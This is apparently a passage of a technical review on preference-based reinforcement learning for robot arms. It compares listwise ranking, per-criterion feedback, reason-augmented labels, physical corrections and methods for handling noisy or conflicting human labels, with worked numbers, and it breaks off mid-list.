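*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) builds long rankings from ordinary two-clip questions. The method, LiRE, keeps a list of clips ordered from worst to best and adds each new clip by binary insertion. The person first compares the new clip with the one in the middle of the list. If the new clip is better, the next comparison is with the middle of the upper half, and so on until only one place is left.

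Inserting the second segment takes one comparison. The third and fourth take at most two each, the fifth to eighth three each, and the ninth and tenth four each, so the total is at most 25. The finished list orders all 45 pairs of the ten segments, so the program can train the reward model on 45 labels after asking at most 25 questions.

The 45 labels contain no more information than the 25 answers. Sorting requires the person to compare every pair of neighbours in the final list, so a reward model that fits the 25 answers already ranks all 45 pairs correctly. The extra labels change the emphasis in training, because the best segment wins nine pairs and the fifth-best wins five, which pushes their total rewards apart. Choi and colleagues call this second-order preference, meaning how strongly a person prefers one segment to another. Rank is only a rough guide to this strength, since the top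 two segments may be nearly equal and the third far worse.

A list of ten segments also covers less behaviour than 25 separate queries, which would show the person 50 different segments. Seeing the same clips again might help the person answer faster, because Christiano and colleagues' labellers spent much of their time working out what a short clip showed.

One wrong answer can produce several wrong labels. Suppose the tenth segment is better than all the others, but the person wrongly judges it worse than the fifth of the nine already in the list. The search continues in the lower half, and the segment ends up below five segments that it should rank above. One wrong answer out of 25 produces five wrong labels out of 45, so the error rate rises from 4% to 11%. Mistakes between similar segments do less harm. If the new segment is only slightly better than the fifth, the same wrong answer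 puts it one place too low and makes one label wrong.

To test the effect of wrong answers, Choi and colleagues reversed up to 30% of a scripted teacher's choices. The success rate fell less with LiRE than with independent pairs. On a lever-pulling task, LiRE with 30% wrong answers still did better than independent pairs with none. They also report that LiRE remained effective with human labels.

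Part of LiRE's advantage comes from a change that costs the labeller nothing. It removes the exponentials from the Bradley-Terry formula and keeps every total positive, so the probability depends on the ratio of the totals:

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) = \frac{R(\sigma^1)}{R(\sigma^1) + R(\sigma^0)}$$

Suppose people prefer clip B to clip A 80% of the time, and clip C to clip B 80% of the time. In the usual formula, each step adds log 4 = 1.39, so the totals for A, B and C might be 1, 2.39 and 3.77. In the ratio formula, each step multiplies the total by four, giving 1, 4 and 16. The ratio formula therefore widens the differences at the top of the scale, where the policy has to distinguish a good movement from a nearly good one.

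The table shows success rates on three Meta-World tasks with 500 scripted labels each.

| Task | Independent pairs, usual formula | Ranked lists, usual formula | Independent pairs, ratio formula | Ranked lists, ratio formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a box | 10% | 23% | 11% | 52% |
| Turn a dial | 50% | 66% | 77% | 79% |
| Pull a lever | 51% | 58% | 70% | 96% |

The new formula alone gives almost all of the improvement for the dial, but for the box neither change does much without the other. Over all eight Meta-World tasks tested, the average rises from 40% with independent pairs and the usual formula to 75% with LiRE. On pressing a button behind a wall, LiRE with 100 labels did better than training on the ground-truth reward, which suggests that the learned reward was easier for the policy to learn from.

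SeqRank, a sequential ranking method from 2023, builds much shorter lists. It compares each new segment with one the person has already seen. If the person prefers A to B and B to C, the program adds a label for A over C. If the person prefers both A and C to B, it adds nothing, because either A or C could rank higher. In Choi and colleagues' tests, SeqRank produced 2.2 labels per answer and LiRE produced 11.3, but SeqRank used about twice as many segments. With the ratio formula, SeqRank's average success rate was 62%, about midway between the two averages above.

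Both methods need control over which clips the person compares. *ResponseRank* (2025) avoids this by inferring the strength of a preference from an outside signal, such as how long the person took to answer. It ranks the comparisons themselves by this signal, without asking the person any extra questions.

### Ties as a third answer

In LiRE, the person can also call two segments equally good. The new segment then joins the other segment's group and the search stops, which saves a lot of questions. Choi and colleagues limited each list to 100 answers, and a typical list held about 47 segments in nine groups, so each segment needed about two answers.

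The method assumes that if A ties with B and B ties with C, then A ties with C. Human judgments often break this rule. For example, suppose three clips leave the window 40%, 45% and 50% shut, and a person can see a difference of ten points but not five. They will call the first two clips equal and the last two equal, so the program will record the first and last as equal, even though the person could have told them apart.

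Ties also hide differences that the reward model could use. When Choi and colleagues had the scripted teacher call more pairs equal, LiRE performed worse. When the teacher called the most pairs equal, LiRE did no better than independent pairs with the same formula on a task that involved pressing a button from above.

A tie should mean that the two clips are equally good, and a skipped query should mean that the person couldn't judge them, so only ties should get a label of 0.5. Torne and colleagues let people mark two attempts as equivalent but leave those labels out of training. Excluding them is safer if people use the tie button when they are unsure, but it also discards real ties.

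### One judgment for each criterion

Freeform Preference Learning (FPL), a method by Torne and colleagues, lets a person say that one attempt is faster and another safer. The person watches two complete attempts side by side, names criteria in ordinary words, such as "speed" or "hygiene", and picks the better attempt on each. With five criteria, one viewing gives up to five bits of information, or fewer if the answers tend to agree.

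A single reward model learns from all the criteria. It is a vision-language model, which takes images and text, and its input is the question "What is the score for speed?" along with camera frames from the attempt. At each step it produces a score based on the frames so far, and the scores add up to a total R(τ | l) for attempt τ on criterion l. Write τ⁺ for the attempt the person preferred on criterion l_k and τ⁻ for the other. The loss for one pair is the Bradley-Terry loss summed over the criteria:

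$$L = \sum_k \log\left(1 + e^{-(R(\tau_k^+ \mid l_k) - R(\tau_k^- \mid l_k))}\right)$$

The model takes each criterion as text, so what it learns about "fast" can also apply to "speed". If each criterion had a separate network, someone would have to fix the list of criteria in advance and merge the synonyms. For the task of plating toast, labellers used 41 different names for six topics.

The policy learns to imitate every attempt in the dataset, good or bad, with the attempt's scores written into its instructions, so the scores are never combined into a single reward. Suppose hygiene scores average 4 with a standard deviation of 2, and in one attempt the robot grabs the toast with its fingers and scores 1. The policy trains on that attempt with the instruction "hygiene: −1.5". After training, a user can write "hygiene: 2" and the policy produces the kind of movement that went with high hygiene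 scores, though somebody still has to choose these target values.

Torne and colleagues tested FPL on a real Franka arm with four tasks, using 20 attempts per method. They compared it with three baselines. The first imitates the demonstrations and the robot's successful attempts, and uses no preferences. The other two are versions of ordinary preference learning, which asks only which attempt is better overall. Both train their policies the same way as FPL, but one uses as many pairs as FPL and the other aims for as many labels.

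| Task | Pairs in FPL | Imitation | Overall preference, equal pairs | Overall preference, matched labels | FPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set a table | 325 | 65% | 64% | 77% | 94% |
| Plate toast | 295 | 30% | 0% | 10% | 70% |
| Fold shorts | 239 | 25% | 25% | 30% | 55% |
| Put a cube in a chosen bowl | 250 | 29% | 43% | 19% | 81% |
| Average | | 37% | 33% | 34% | 75% |

The reported gain of 38 percentage points is the difference between FPL's 75% and the 37% of the runner-up, the imitation method. The paper's summary attributes this gain to all six tasks, but it comes from the four real ones. The cube task favours FPL because the target bowl changes and a single overall score can't represent which bowl the user wants. Without that task, the gain over imitation is 33 points.

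The pairs came from 928 robot attempts, and training also used 386 demonstrations. Labellers gave 1,477 labels for the toast task. If they judged every criterion for every pair on the other tasks, the total was about 6,200 labels from 1,109 pairs. That is far more labelling than fits in one sitting, though it covers four tasks.

Neither baseline used the same amount of human time as FPL. Each label took about 1.85 times as long when people gave only one per pair, because they had to watch two videos for it. Matching the roughly 1,480 toast labels therefore took almost twice as much human time as FPL. The equal-pairs baseline took only about 37% as much time as FPL, if the same ratio holds for five criteria. For the shorts, matching the number of labels was impractical, so the experimenters stopped at 1,336 labels, but they say this still took longer than FPL. On every task, FPL beat a baseline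 that used more human time, so extra labelling effort doesn't explain its lead.

In simulation, the better reward explains less of FPL's success. One task was to place bread and a can in the right boxes in the right order. With 70 pairs labelled on five criteria, FPL succeeded in 84% of attempts. The baseline, with 350 overall preferences, succeeded in 79%, a difference within the spread between runs. When Torne and colleagues kept FPL's reward model but trained the policy by weighting good attempts more heavily instead of training it on scores, success fell to 18%. On this task, training the policy on scores mattered much more than asking about separate criteria.

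Separate scores also helped in the other simulated task, where the arm had to put a nut on the right-hand peg quickly but the demonstrations included fast movements only for the left-hand peg. With 100 pairs and separate scores for speed and peg, FPL combined both criteria and placed the nut on the right-hand peg faster than any demonstration had. Policies trained on overall preferences placed it correctly in about 90% of attempts or more but took over 50% longer than FPL.

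### Reasons and causal confusion

A reward model may learn to reward something that merely accompanies the preferred behaviour, such as being near the handle instead of closing the window. Researchers call this causal confusion. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that should pick up a box large enough for some toys. In every query the large box is red and the small one is blue, so a reward for picking up red boxes fits all the labels. The mistake appears only when the choice is between a large blue box and a small red one.

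A new pair with different colours would correct the reward, but someone has to think to make one. With the ReCouPLe method, the labeller instead gives a reason for their choice, such as "the cube is larger".

A neural network turns each clip into a list of numbers, φ. A frozen language model turns the task description into a list θ of the same length, and the reason into another, ψ. The clip's reward is the inner product of φ and θ. ReCouPLe splits φ into a part that lies along the reason and a remainder at right angles to it:

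$$\phi_\parallel = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_\perp = \phi - \phi_\parallel$$

Suppose ψ is (1, 0) and θ is (0.8, 0.6), and the network gives the preferred clip φ = (1, 1) and the other clip (0, 0). The reward gap is 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, of which 0.8 lies along the reason. Ordinary training would use only the total of 1.4. ReCouPLe applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the 0.8 alone, which gives a predicted probability of 0.69, and adds a penalty of 0.6² = 0.36 for the remaining 0.6. Training therefore makes the clips differ along the reason and agree elsewhere. A further penalty keeps the part along the reason from making up the whole reward.

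The penalty on the remainder suits pairs that differ only in the way the reason states. For pairs that differ in many ways, Hwang and colleagues use a looser version, which requires only that the gap along the reason be larger than the gap outside it.

The network can't learn from a sentence about size alone which feature of an image is size. If all the large cubes were red, it could encode redness along ψ and still satisfy every loss. The experiments avoid this by training on several tasks at once. The larger cube is red in the picking task and blue in the bin-placing task, but the reason given is the same, so only size fits both. The method therefore seems to need reasons that recur in situations where the misleading feature changes.

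Hwang and colleagues tested the reward models on scenes with the colours swapped. The table shows the average share of pairs each model ranked correctly, with ReCouPLe in its stricter version.

| Input and number of training tasks | Same training tasks, no reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Object positions, sizes and colours, two tasks | 71.0% | 88.0% |
| Object positions, sizes and colours, four tasks | 86.4% | 87.8% |
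| Camera images, two tasks | 42.0% | 84.7% |
| Camera images, four tasks | 70.5% | 98.5% |

Reasons helped most with camera images, where colour is easy to pick up. They added almost nothing with direct measurements and four tasks, probably because the variety of tasks had already shown that colour was unreliable.

These models trained on 1,000 pairs per task for direct measurements and 500 for images. With 200 pairs per task, reasons still raised accuracy on picking up the larger cube from 57% to 73%. People wouldn't have to explain every answer. Accuracy on the same task was 78% when a quarter of the 1,000 labels had reasons and 82% when all of them did.

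The benefit of reasons can also carry over to a new task. Hwang and colleagues trained a reward model on three Meta-World tasks, pushing a puck, pushing it past a wall and carrying it over a wall, with 2,000 pairs and reasons for each. They then tested it on carrying a puck with no wall, a task for which it had no labels. Accuracy was 66% with the stricter version and 63% with the looser one, against 55% without reasons and 50% for guessing. They report that policies trained on these rewards succeeded up to twice as often. A reward model that is wrong on a third of pairs is weak, but it could be a useful starting point for training on a few new labels.

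A program supplied all the labels and reasons. In Meta-World, it drew each reason at random from the components of the ground-truth reward, favouring those that contributed most to the preferred clip's higher reward. People may give a plausible reason that didn't drive their choice, and ReCouPLe would then train the reward on the wrong feature. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be noisy or costly to collect. They ran no tests on a physical robot.

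### Demonstrations, corrections and interventions

People also reveal preferences when they physically move the robot. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) turns all three kinds of input into comparisons so one reward model can learn from them.

- A person guides the arm through the whole task. The program makes smooth random variations of that path and labels the person's own path as better than each of them.
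- The robot moves by itself and the person pushes it onto a different path for part of the task. The program labels the corrected part as better than what the robot was doing, and also better than random variations of the correction.
- The person ranks several of the robot's attempts. The program uses only the pairs in that ranking.

The losses for all these comparisons are added together. One push can produce many labels, but most of them depend on the assumption that the person's movement was an intentional improvement and better than anything close to it. If the demonstration is clumsy, some of the random variations may be better than the original.

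Fifteen people taught a Franka arm one of three tasks: carrying a cup close to the table, keeping away from the user, or scooping and pouring. Each person gave two demonstrations, two corrections and two preferences, and the whole process took about ten minutes. On every task, the resulting paths were closer to the ideal than those from two of the three comparison methods. On keeping away from the user, they were closer than those from all three. All methods used six inputs, though not of the same kinds. Participants also marked the goal position each time, and the program planned a path directly from the reward instead of learning by trial and error, so the labels had to supply less information than in most of the experiments above.

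In simulation, Mehta and Losey held the number of inputs at six and varied the mixture. Two of each of the three kinds worked better than six of one kind or three each of two kinds. A demonstration outlines the task, and a correction can then fix what the robot still gets wrong.

Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, make a weaker assumption about why a person steps in. An operator watches a Franka arm learn and takes over with a hand controller when it does something undesirable. The program records the operator's action a_p as preferred to the action a_w that the policy proposed at that moment. The operator's action only has to be better than the policy's, not the best one available.

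OHP-RL uses these preferences to train the policy directly, without a reward model. For an action a that the current policy would take in the same state s, the loss is

$$L = \beta(s)\left(\|a - a_p\| - \|a - a_w\|\right)$$

which moves the policy towards the operator's action and away from the rejected one. The weight β(s) depends on a critic, a network that estimates how much reward each action will lead to. Its target is the logistic function of the operator's action value minus the policy's. If the values are 0.8 and 0.3, the target is 0.62. If the policy catches up, it falls to 0.5, and if the policy then leads by 0.5, to 0.38. The operator's influence therefore weakens as the policy improves, but it doesn't disappear. In states where nobody intervened, training pushes β towards zero, so the method doesn't treat the operator's silence as approval.

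The robot also gets a reward of 1 when an image classifier detects success, and it starts with some successful demonstrations. When Mo and colleagues removed the part of policy training that uses this reward, success at pressing a bell fell from 100% to 34%. The full method, OHP-RL, succeeded in 100% of attempts at pressing the bell, 70% at pushing a ball and 68% at moving a sandbag. SILRI, which trains a separate network to imitate the interventions, reached 100%, 46% and 66% on the same tasks, so OHP-RL was clearly better only at pushing the ball.

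On the sandbag task, operators normally steered the arm back towards a good path. Mo and colleagues also tested a version in which operators only moved it away from danger, whether or not this helped with the task. SILRI's success rate fell from 66% to 30%, and OHP-RL's from 68% to 52%. Imitating these moves works badly because a move to safety is a poor example of how to carry a sandbag. Treating the move only as better than what the robot was about to do is closer to what the operator meant, but that is also wrong if someone moves the arm aside just to pick up a dropped tool.

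## Coping with wrong and inconsistent labels

Someone who answers a hundred queries will get some of them wrong, and the reward model trains on those answers as if they were right. In Hejna and Sadigh's Reacher test, performance declined when a user's label accuracy fell below about 75%. A label that looks wrong can have any of four causes, and each calls for a different response.

- The person slips. They know which clip is better but press the wrong button or miss the moment that mattered.
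- The clips are too similar to judge, so the person guesses.
- People want different things. One wants the window shut quickly and another wants it shut gently.
- The person judges something that the ground-truth reward omits, such as the bang when the window hits its frame.

A single answer looks the same in all four cases, but repeating the query with the same person and with others would usually distinguish them.

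| Cause | Same person, asked again | Other people | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Usually changes the answer | Mostly choose the other clip | Discount the label |
| Clips too similar | Changes it about half the time | Split about evenly | Record a tie or drop the query |
| Different wants | Repeats the answer | Split, but each person is consistent | Learn more than one reward |
| Criterion missing from the benchmark | Repeats the answer | Mostly agree with the person | Keep the label |

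Repeating queries uses up part of a small label budget, so the methods below try to avoid it, which makes label noise hard to measure. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) cites a 25% disagreement rate between labellers as evidence of realistic error rates. Two labellers who each independently mislabel 15% of queries would disagree about that often (2 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.255), but so might two labellers who make no mistakes and have different preferences.

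### Labels that contradict the benchmark's reward

Experimenters usually count a human label as wrong if it contradicts the ground-truth reward. This is reasonable for a scripted teacher, which only reports that reward, but a person may have better information or other aims. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, human labellers preferred clips in which the Ant robot stood upright. Some of their answers would probably count as errors under the benchmark's reward, yet the robot learned better from their labels than from the script's.

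Someone who guesses every answer contradicts the benchmark's reward on about half of the pairs, so carelessness alone can't push the rate of contradiction much above 50%. If the rate is clearly higher, people are probably following some other criterion consistently, or have misunderstood which button means "better". A program that "corrects" such labels to match the benchmark's reward may remove the preferences people meant to express.

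The finished policy's score doesn't settle the matter, because the benchmark computes it from the same reward and because it can be high even when the learned reward is poor. In one of Rajaram and colleagues' tests, a reward model fitted to human labels for a one-legged hopping robot correlated at −0.09 with the benchmark's reward. The policy trained on it still scored 90, against 81 for a policy trained on the benchmark's reward. The dataset contained many expert movements, and offline training tends to stay close to the data. Yang and colleagues avoided this family of datasets in their main tests because of a related problem called the survival instinct, in which offline training produces good policies even from wrong rewards. On human-labelled data from Adroit, a simulated robot hand, Rajaram and colleagues found that scores varied widely between runs and hardly differed between methods,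 so those scores are also weak evidence about the labels.

### Programs that imitate human mistakes

To study errors under controlled conditions, researchers make the scripted teacher less reliable. The standard set of faulty teachers comes from B-Pref, a benchmark that Kimin Lee, Laura Smith, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel published in 2021. Most of it fits into one formula. For segments of H steps with ground-truth rewards r_t, the teacher prefers segment 1 with probability

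$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}(r^1_t - r^0_t)}}$$

- The random teacher has a finite β. If one clip leads by 1, it chooses that clip 73% of the time with β = 1 and 99% of the time with β = 5.
- The short-sighted teacher has γ below 1, so the end of a clip counts most. Suppose one clip earns 4, 1 and 0 over three steps and another earns 0, 1 and 2. The totals are 5 and 3, but with γ = 0.5 they become 1.5 and 2.5, and the teacher tends to choose the worse clip.
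- The mistaken teacher reverses its answer with a fixed probability.
- The skipping teacher gives no answer if neither clip earns enough reward.
- The tying teacher calls two clips equal if their totals are close.

B-Pref showed that reversing only 10% of the labels could make the robot perform much worse. Most later work on noise has used the simulated "mistaken" teacher, which is equally likely to mislabel any pair. People's errors probably depend on the pair, since two nearly closed windows are harder to compare than an open window and a closed one.

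Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, made the chance of an error depend on the behaviour shown. In one version it is

$$N(\sigma^1, \sigma^0) = \min\left(1, \frac{1}{d^2}\right)$$

where d is the distance between the two clips' recorded states and actions. Clips 5 apart have a 4% chance of a reversed label, and clips 2 apart a 25% chance. Another version reverses the labels of the pairs to which the current reward model gives the closest totals. A third makes errors depend on how much the size of the joint torques differs between the clips, and hybrids combine the reward model's uncertainty with one of the other measures.

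These teachers mislabel hard pairs more often than a confused person would. Someone who can't tell two clips apart and guesses is right half the time, but the formula makes the teacher wrong every time if d is 1 or less. In the version based on close totals, an error rate of 20% means the labels on the closest 20% of pairs are all reversed. A person who guessed on close pairs would have to guess on 40% of all pairs to make as many errors.

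Wrong labels can also do less harm when the clips being compared are similar, because those clips deserve similar rewards anyway. When Li and colleagues had a small vision-language model label images of a pole-balancing task, 46% of its labels were wrong, mostly on similar images. A policy trained with these labels still learned to balance the pole, but one trained with the same share of errors spread uniformly failed completely.

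### A flip probability in the likelihood

The simplest remedy is to tell the reward model that slips happen. Let Δ be the chosen clip's lead in total reward according to the reward model, and let ε be the probability that a person reports the opposite of what they meant. The probability of the observed label is then

$$P = (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}} + \varepsilon\,\frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta}}$$

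Christiano and colleagues assume that labellers answer at random 10% of the time. This gives the same formula with ε = 0.05, because half of the random answers are correct by chance.

Suppose the reward model scores the chosen clip 4 points lower than the other, so Δ = −4. The plain Bradley-Terry model gives this label a probability of 0.018, a loss of 4.02 and a derivative of magnitude 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. If we assume that people press the wrong button 10% of the time (ε = 0.1), the probability becomes 0.9 × 0.018 + 0.1 × 0.982 = 0.114. The loss falls to 2.17 and the derivative to 0.12, so the label has about an eighth as much influence as before. Wrong presses account for 0.098 of the 0.114, so under these assumptions there is an 86% chance that the person pressed the wrong button.

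A label that contradicts the reward model less strongly keeps most of its influence. With Δ = −0.5, the derivative falls only from 0.62 to 0.47. The reduction is also reversible, because the old label automatically regains its weight if later labels change how the reward model scores the two clips.

One weakness of the formula, shared by most of the methods below, is that ε is the same for every pair. The Bradley-Terry part allows for more errors when two totals are close, but the formula doesn't account for a person who regularly misses one particular thing, such as a small object at the edge of the picture.

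### Filtering by loss

RIME, which Jie Cheng and colleagues published in 2024, makes a firmer decision about each label. It measures the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the label and the reward model's prediction, which for a two-way label equals the cross-entropy loss. RIME keeps labels with a low loss, reverses those with a high loss, and leaves out those in between. One of the two thresholds changes during training. If the thresholds were 2 and 4, RIME would reverse the label with a loss of 4.02 in the example above, and the reward model would train on the opposite of what the person said.

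Li and colleagues report that RIME works well with up to about 30% uniform errors, and they then tested it on their own kinds of error. They used RIME's settings, apparently with 1,000 labels for the walker and cheetah and 4,000 for the four-legged robot. The table shows average final returns over five runs.

| Robot and error rate | Uniform errors | Errors on similar clips | Errors on close totals | Both combined |
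|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 10% | 848 | 777 | 918 | 762 |
| Walker, 30% | 363 | 517 | 498 | 369 |
| Cheetah, 10% | 652 | 585 | 550 | 562 |
| Cheetah, 30% | 473 | 381 | 182 | 295 |
| Four-legged, 10% | 575 | 443 | 460 | 326 |
| Four-legged, 30% | 313 | 214 | 195 | 156 |

At a 10% error rate, RIME did worse than it did with uniform errors in 20 of the 24 combinations of robot and error type tested. Errors on close totals are hard to catch because a reversed label contradicts the prediction only slightly, so its loss stays low. The walker's results often showed the reverse, and the spread between runs is large (the mean of 575 has a standard deviation of 270), so the overall pattern is better evidence than any single row.

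Li and colleagues also compared RIME with three methods that don't try to remove errors: PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE, which rewards the robot for exploring where its reward models disagree. RIME missed first place in 94% of the cheetah settings, 63% of the walker settings and 56% of the four-legged robot settings. They conclude that denoising often fails on this kind of error. The cheetah results support that, but four equally good methods would each miss first place in 75% of settings, so RIME did better than an average competitor on the other two robots.

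### Three reward models that teach one another

A reward model that filters its own training data can reinforce its own mistakes. If it has wrongly learned to reward the robot for being near the handle, labels that contradict this have a high loss, so the filter removes them. *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains three reward models that choose labels for one another.

1. Each model computes its loss on every label in a batch.
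2. It selects the 60% of labels with the lowest loss.
3. Model 1 passes its selection to model 2, model 2 to model 3, and model 3 to model 1. Each model trains only on what it receives.

The models start from different random weights and see the data in different orders, so they shouldn't all make the same mistakes. On Meta-World's nail-hammering task, with 40% of the labels reversed at random, this method worked better than letting each model train on its own selection, which in turn worked better than no filtering.

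On the same task, 60 out of every 100 labels were correct to begin with. The program kept 60, of which about 48 (80%) were correct, so it removed about 28 of the 40 wrong labels and 12 of the 60 correct ones. The same rule would discard 40 out of 100 labels even if none were wrong. Huang and colleagues found that the share of labels kept should ideally match the share that are correct, which nobody knows when the labels come from people.

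TREND also uses one to three expert demonstrations per task. The policy learns to imitate them before the first query and continues to train on them afterwards. Demonstrations made up half of each training batch at the start and a quarter after 50,000 steps. On a button-pressing task with 40% of the labels wrong, PEBBLE failed completely, the three reward models without demonstrations reached about 40% success, and adding one demonstration raised this to about 90%. TREND exceeded 80% on all three of its tasks at that error rate, and it also beat versions of PEBBLE and RIME that had the same demonstrations.

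These results don't show that the method works with a hundred labels. Huang and colleagues don't report how many labels they used, but say that their other settings follow PEBBLE, which used thousands of labels on Meta-World tasks. Their scripted teacher also made only uniform errors, and Li and colleagues couldn't test TREND on other kinds of error because they found no public code for it.

### Similarity to preferred examples

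Rajaram and colleagues avoid judging individual labels with SARA, a method that breaks up the pairs and puts every winning clip in one set and every losing clip in another. Clips from tied pairs go into both sets.

1. One network turns each clip into a list of numbers.
2. The program splits each set at random into two halves, and another network summarises each half as a single list.
3. Training makes the summaries of the two winning halves similar to each other and different from those of the losing halves. The halves change at every pass through the data, so the networks can't rely on particular clips.
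4. After training, the program summarises all the winning clips together. The reward at each moment is the cosine similarity between this summary and the robot's movement so far.

A wrong label places a poor clip among the preferred ones. The clip should have little effect on the summary of the preferred clips because it has little in common with the others. In a Bradley-Terry model, the same label directly pushes the reward in the wrong direction.

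SARA was tested offline on human labels for 100 to 500 pairs per dataset, with some labels deliberately reversed in addition to any mistakes the labelers had already made. The baseline is Preference Transformer, a reward model that also reads movements as sequences but trains on the Bradley-Terry loss. A second version drops up to 30% of the labels at each training step, starting with those that have the highest loss. The table averages the scores over four hopping and walking datasets and two with a robot arm in a kitchen.

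| Labels reversed | Preference Transformer | With loss filtering | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.8 | 75.4 | 77.8 |
| 10% | 77.0 | 73.5 | 78.0 |
| 20% | 67.0 | 71.3 | 77.7 |
| 40% | 61.2 | 64.4 | 70.7 |

SARA's results hardly changed until 40% of the labels were wrong. Policies trained on the benchmark's own reward averaged 76.2, so there was little room to do better, and offline training can succeed on datasets of this kind even with poor rewards. The correlation between learned and benchmark rewards is a more direct comparison. On one walking dataset with 20% of labels reversed, it was 0.56 for SARA and 0.19 for Preference Transformer. On the kitchen datasets it was low throughout, and on one of them it was close to zero even with no labels reversed.

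SARA is stable, but it discards information about which clip beat which. If a person prefers clip A to B and B to C, B appears among both the winners and the losers. The method also rewards resemblance to typical winners, so it has no obvious way to learn that one winner was much better than the others.

Estimating fewer unknowns also gives some protection against wrong labels. Yang and colleagues, who start from pre-trained features, reversed up to 20% of 2,000 scripted labels on four tasks for the four-legged robot. Performance declined gradually and stayed above that of all the earlier offline methods they compared.

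### Why filtering is riskier with few labels

Suppose a person has given 50 labels for closing a window. In 47 of them, the preferred clip shows both the gripper nearer the handle and the window further shut, so the reward model may well have learned to reward being near the handle. In the other three, the person prefers an arm that nudges the window from further away to one that idles beside the handle. If the reward model scores the idling arm's clip 3 higher, each of these labels has a loss of 3.05, probably the highest in the set. A filter that removes high-loss labels would discard the only three that could correct the reward, and a program that reverses them would train the arm to idle.

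If 3 of 50 labels record the same rare but correct judgment, nothing in the data separates them from three random mistakes. With 5,000 labels in the same proportions, 300 would record that judgment. They would still be a minority, but a network can learn the pattern they share, whereas random mistakes have no such pattern.

Careful query selection makes the conflict worse, because disagreement sampling picks pairs whose answers the reward model can't predict reliably, and filtering by loss then discards the answers it predicted worst. After only 10 or 20 labels, the model's predictions are also a poor standard for judging a person's answers.

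In the table above, loss filtering lowered the average score by 1.4 points when no labels were reversed and by 3.5 points when 10% were. It raised the score by 4.3 points with 20% reversed and by 3.2 points with 40% reversed. Filtering did worse than no filtering in nine of the 24 combinations of dataset and error rate. These differences are only suggestive, because scores often varied by 15 points or more between runs, but they fit the explanation that filtering mostly removes good labels when most labels are good.

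With 100 labels, assuming a small probability that each label is flipped therefore seems safer than filtering, because it reduces the influence of a surprising label without deleting it. Asking the person to recheck the few labels with the highest loss would be safer still. Rechecking five labels uses 5% of the labeling budget, and a surprising label that the person confirms is among the most useful the program can have.

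### Learning whom to trust

If several people give labels and the program records who gave which, it can estimate each person's reliability. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give each labeller k a trust value α_k and fit it together with the reward model. The probability that this labeller prefers segment 1 is

$$P_k(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_k (R(\sigma^1) - R(\sigma^0))}}$$

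In the TriTrust method, a positive α_k means that the labeller tends to agree with the shared reward, and a value near zero means that their answers are unrelated to it. If α_k is negative, the labeller tends to choose the worse clip, and the program learns from the reverse of their answers.

Suppose the reward model scores segment 1 higher than segment 0 by 2, and the trust in a labeller is 0.5. The predicted probability that the labeller chooses segment 1 is then 0.73. If the labeller chooses segment 1, the derivative of the loss with respect to trust is (0.73 − 1) × 2 = −0.54, and training raises the trust. If they choose segment 0, the derivative is 0.73 × 2 = 1.46, and training lowers it. For a labeller who answers at random, the derivative averages 0.46, so the trust drifts down. The drift stops at zero trust, where the two derivatives are −1 and 1 and cancel on average.

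The labels alone can't determine the sign of the reward. Changing the sign of the reward and of every trust value leaves all the probabilities the same, but a policy trained on the reversed reward would do the opposite of the task. TriTrust relies on the majority to set the sign. It starts with equal trust in every labeller and a reward of zero for every clip, so the first updates follow whichever side has more labellers.

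In a test with synthetic data and no robot, TriTrust learned the right reward in all 200 runs when three labellers were reliable and one gave reversed answers. With the same labellers but a large random starting reward, it did so in only 36% of runs. When one labeller was reliable and three gave reversed answers, it learned the wrong reward every time.

Hosseini and colleagues then trained robots with four simulated labellers, one of whom gave reversed answers. Each labelled different pairs. When the task was to sweep a block into a hole, TriTrust succeeded in about 85% of attempts, RIME in about half as many, and PEBBLE in almost none. When the fourth labeller answered at random instead, every method learned and the gap narrowed. The test with reversed answers suits TriTrust particularly well because RIME cannot consistently reverse one person's answers.

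A labeller who consistently reverses the correct preference can be more useful than one who labels at random. For the walker with 500 labels, two reliable and three random labellers gave a return of 263. Replacing one of the random labellers with a reversed one raised the return to 533. The advantage had disappeared by 3,000 labels, and it appeared in only three of four such comparisons.

They also tried learning a separate flip probability for each labeller, using the formula from the previous remedy. This method can represent the same three types of labeller. But with two reliable, two random and one reversed labeller, it levelled off at a return of about 850, compared with 950 for TriTrust, and later became unstable.

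Inverting someone's answers assumes that there is one correct reward, that most of the informative labellers follow it, and that each person is equally reliable on every query. Someone who misread the instructions might consistently reverse their answers. A further test showed that a person who reverses only some answers ends up with trust near zero or slightly positive, so the program mostly ignores them. Trust is also hard to estimate from few labels. If four people split 64 labels equally, someone who guesses has about a 4% chance of getting at least 12 of their 16 right, which is the number expected from someone with 75% accuracy. With only five labels each, a guesser has a 19% chance of getting at least four right.

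### Grouping people by what they prefer

TriTrust doesn't account for people who label reliably but have different preferences. If three people prefer a quick robot and one prefers a gentle one, the fourth person's answers about speed look reversed, and inverting them turns them into more votes for speed. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, present PREC, which instead sorts people into groups and learns a reward model for each group. Each person watches one segment at a time and marks it good or bad, which is simpler than the usual comparison between two segments.

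1. A network learns from everyone's recorded segments to predict how the state will change at the next step. It uses no labels, so wrong labels can't affect the features it learns.
2. The program sets up K small reward models on top of these features, where K is the number of groups the designer can support.
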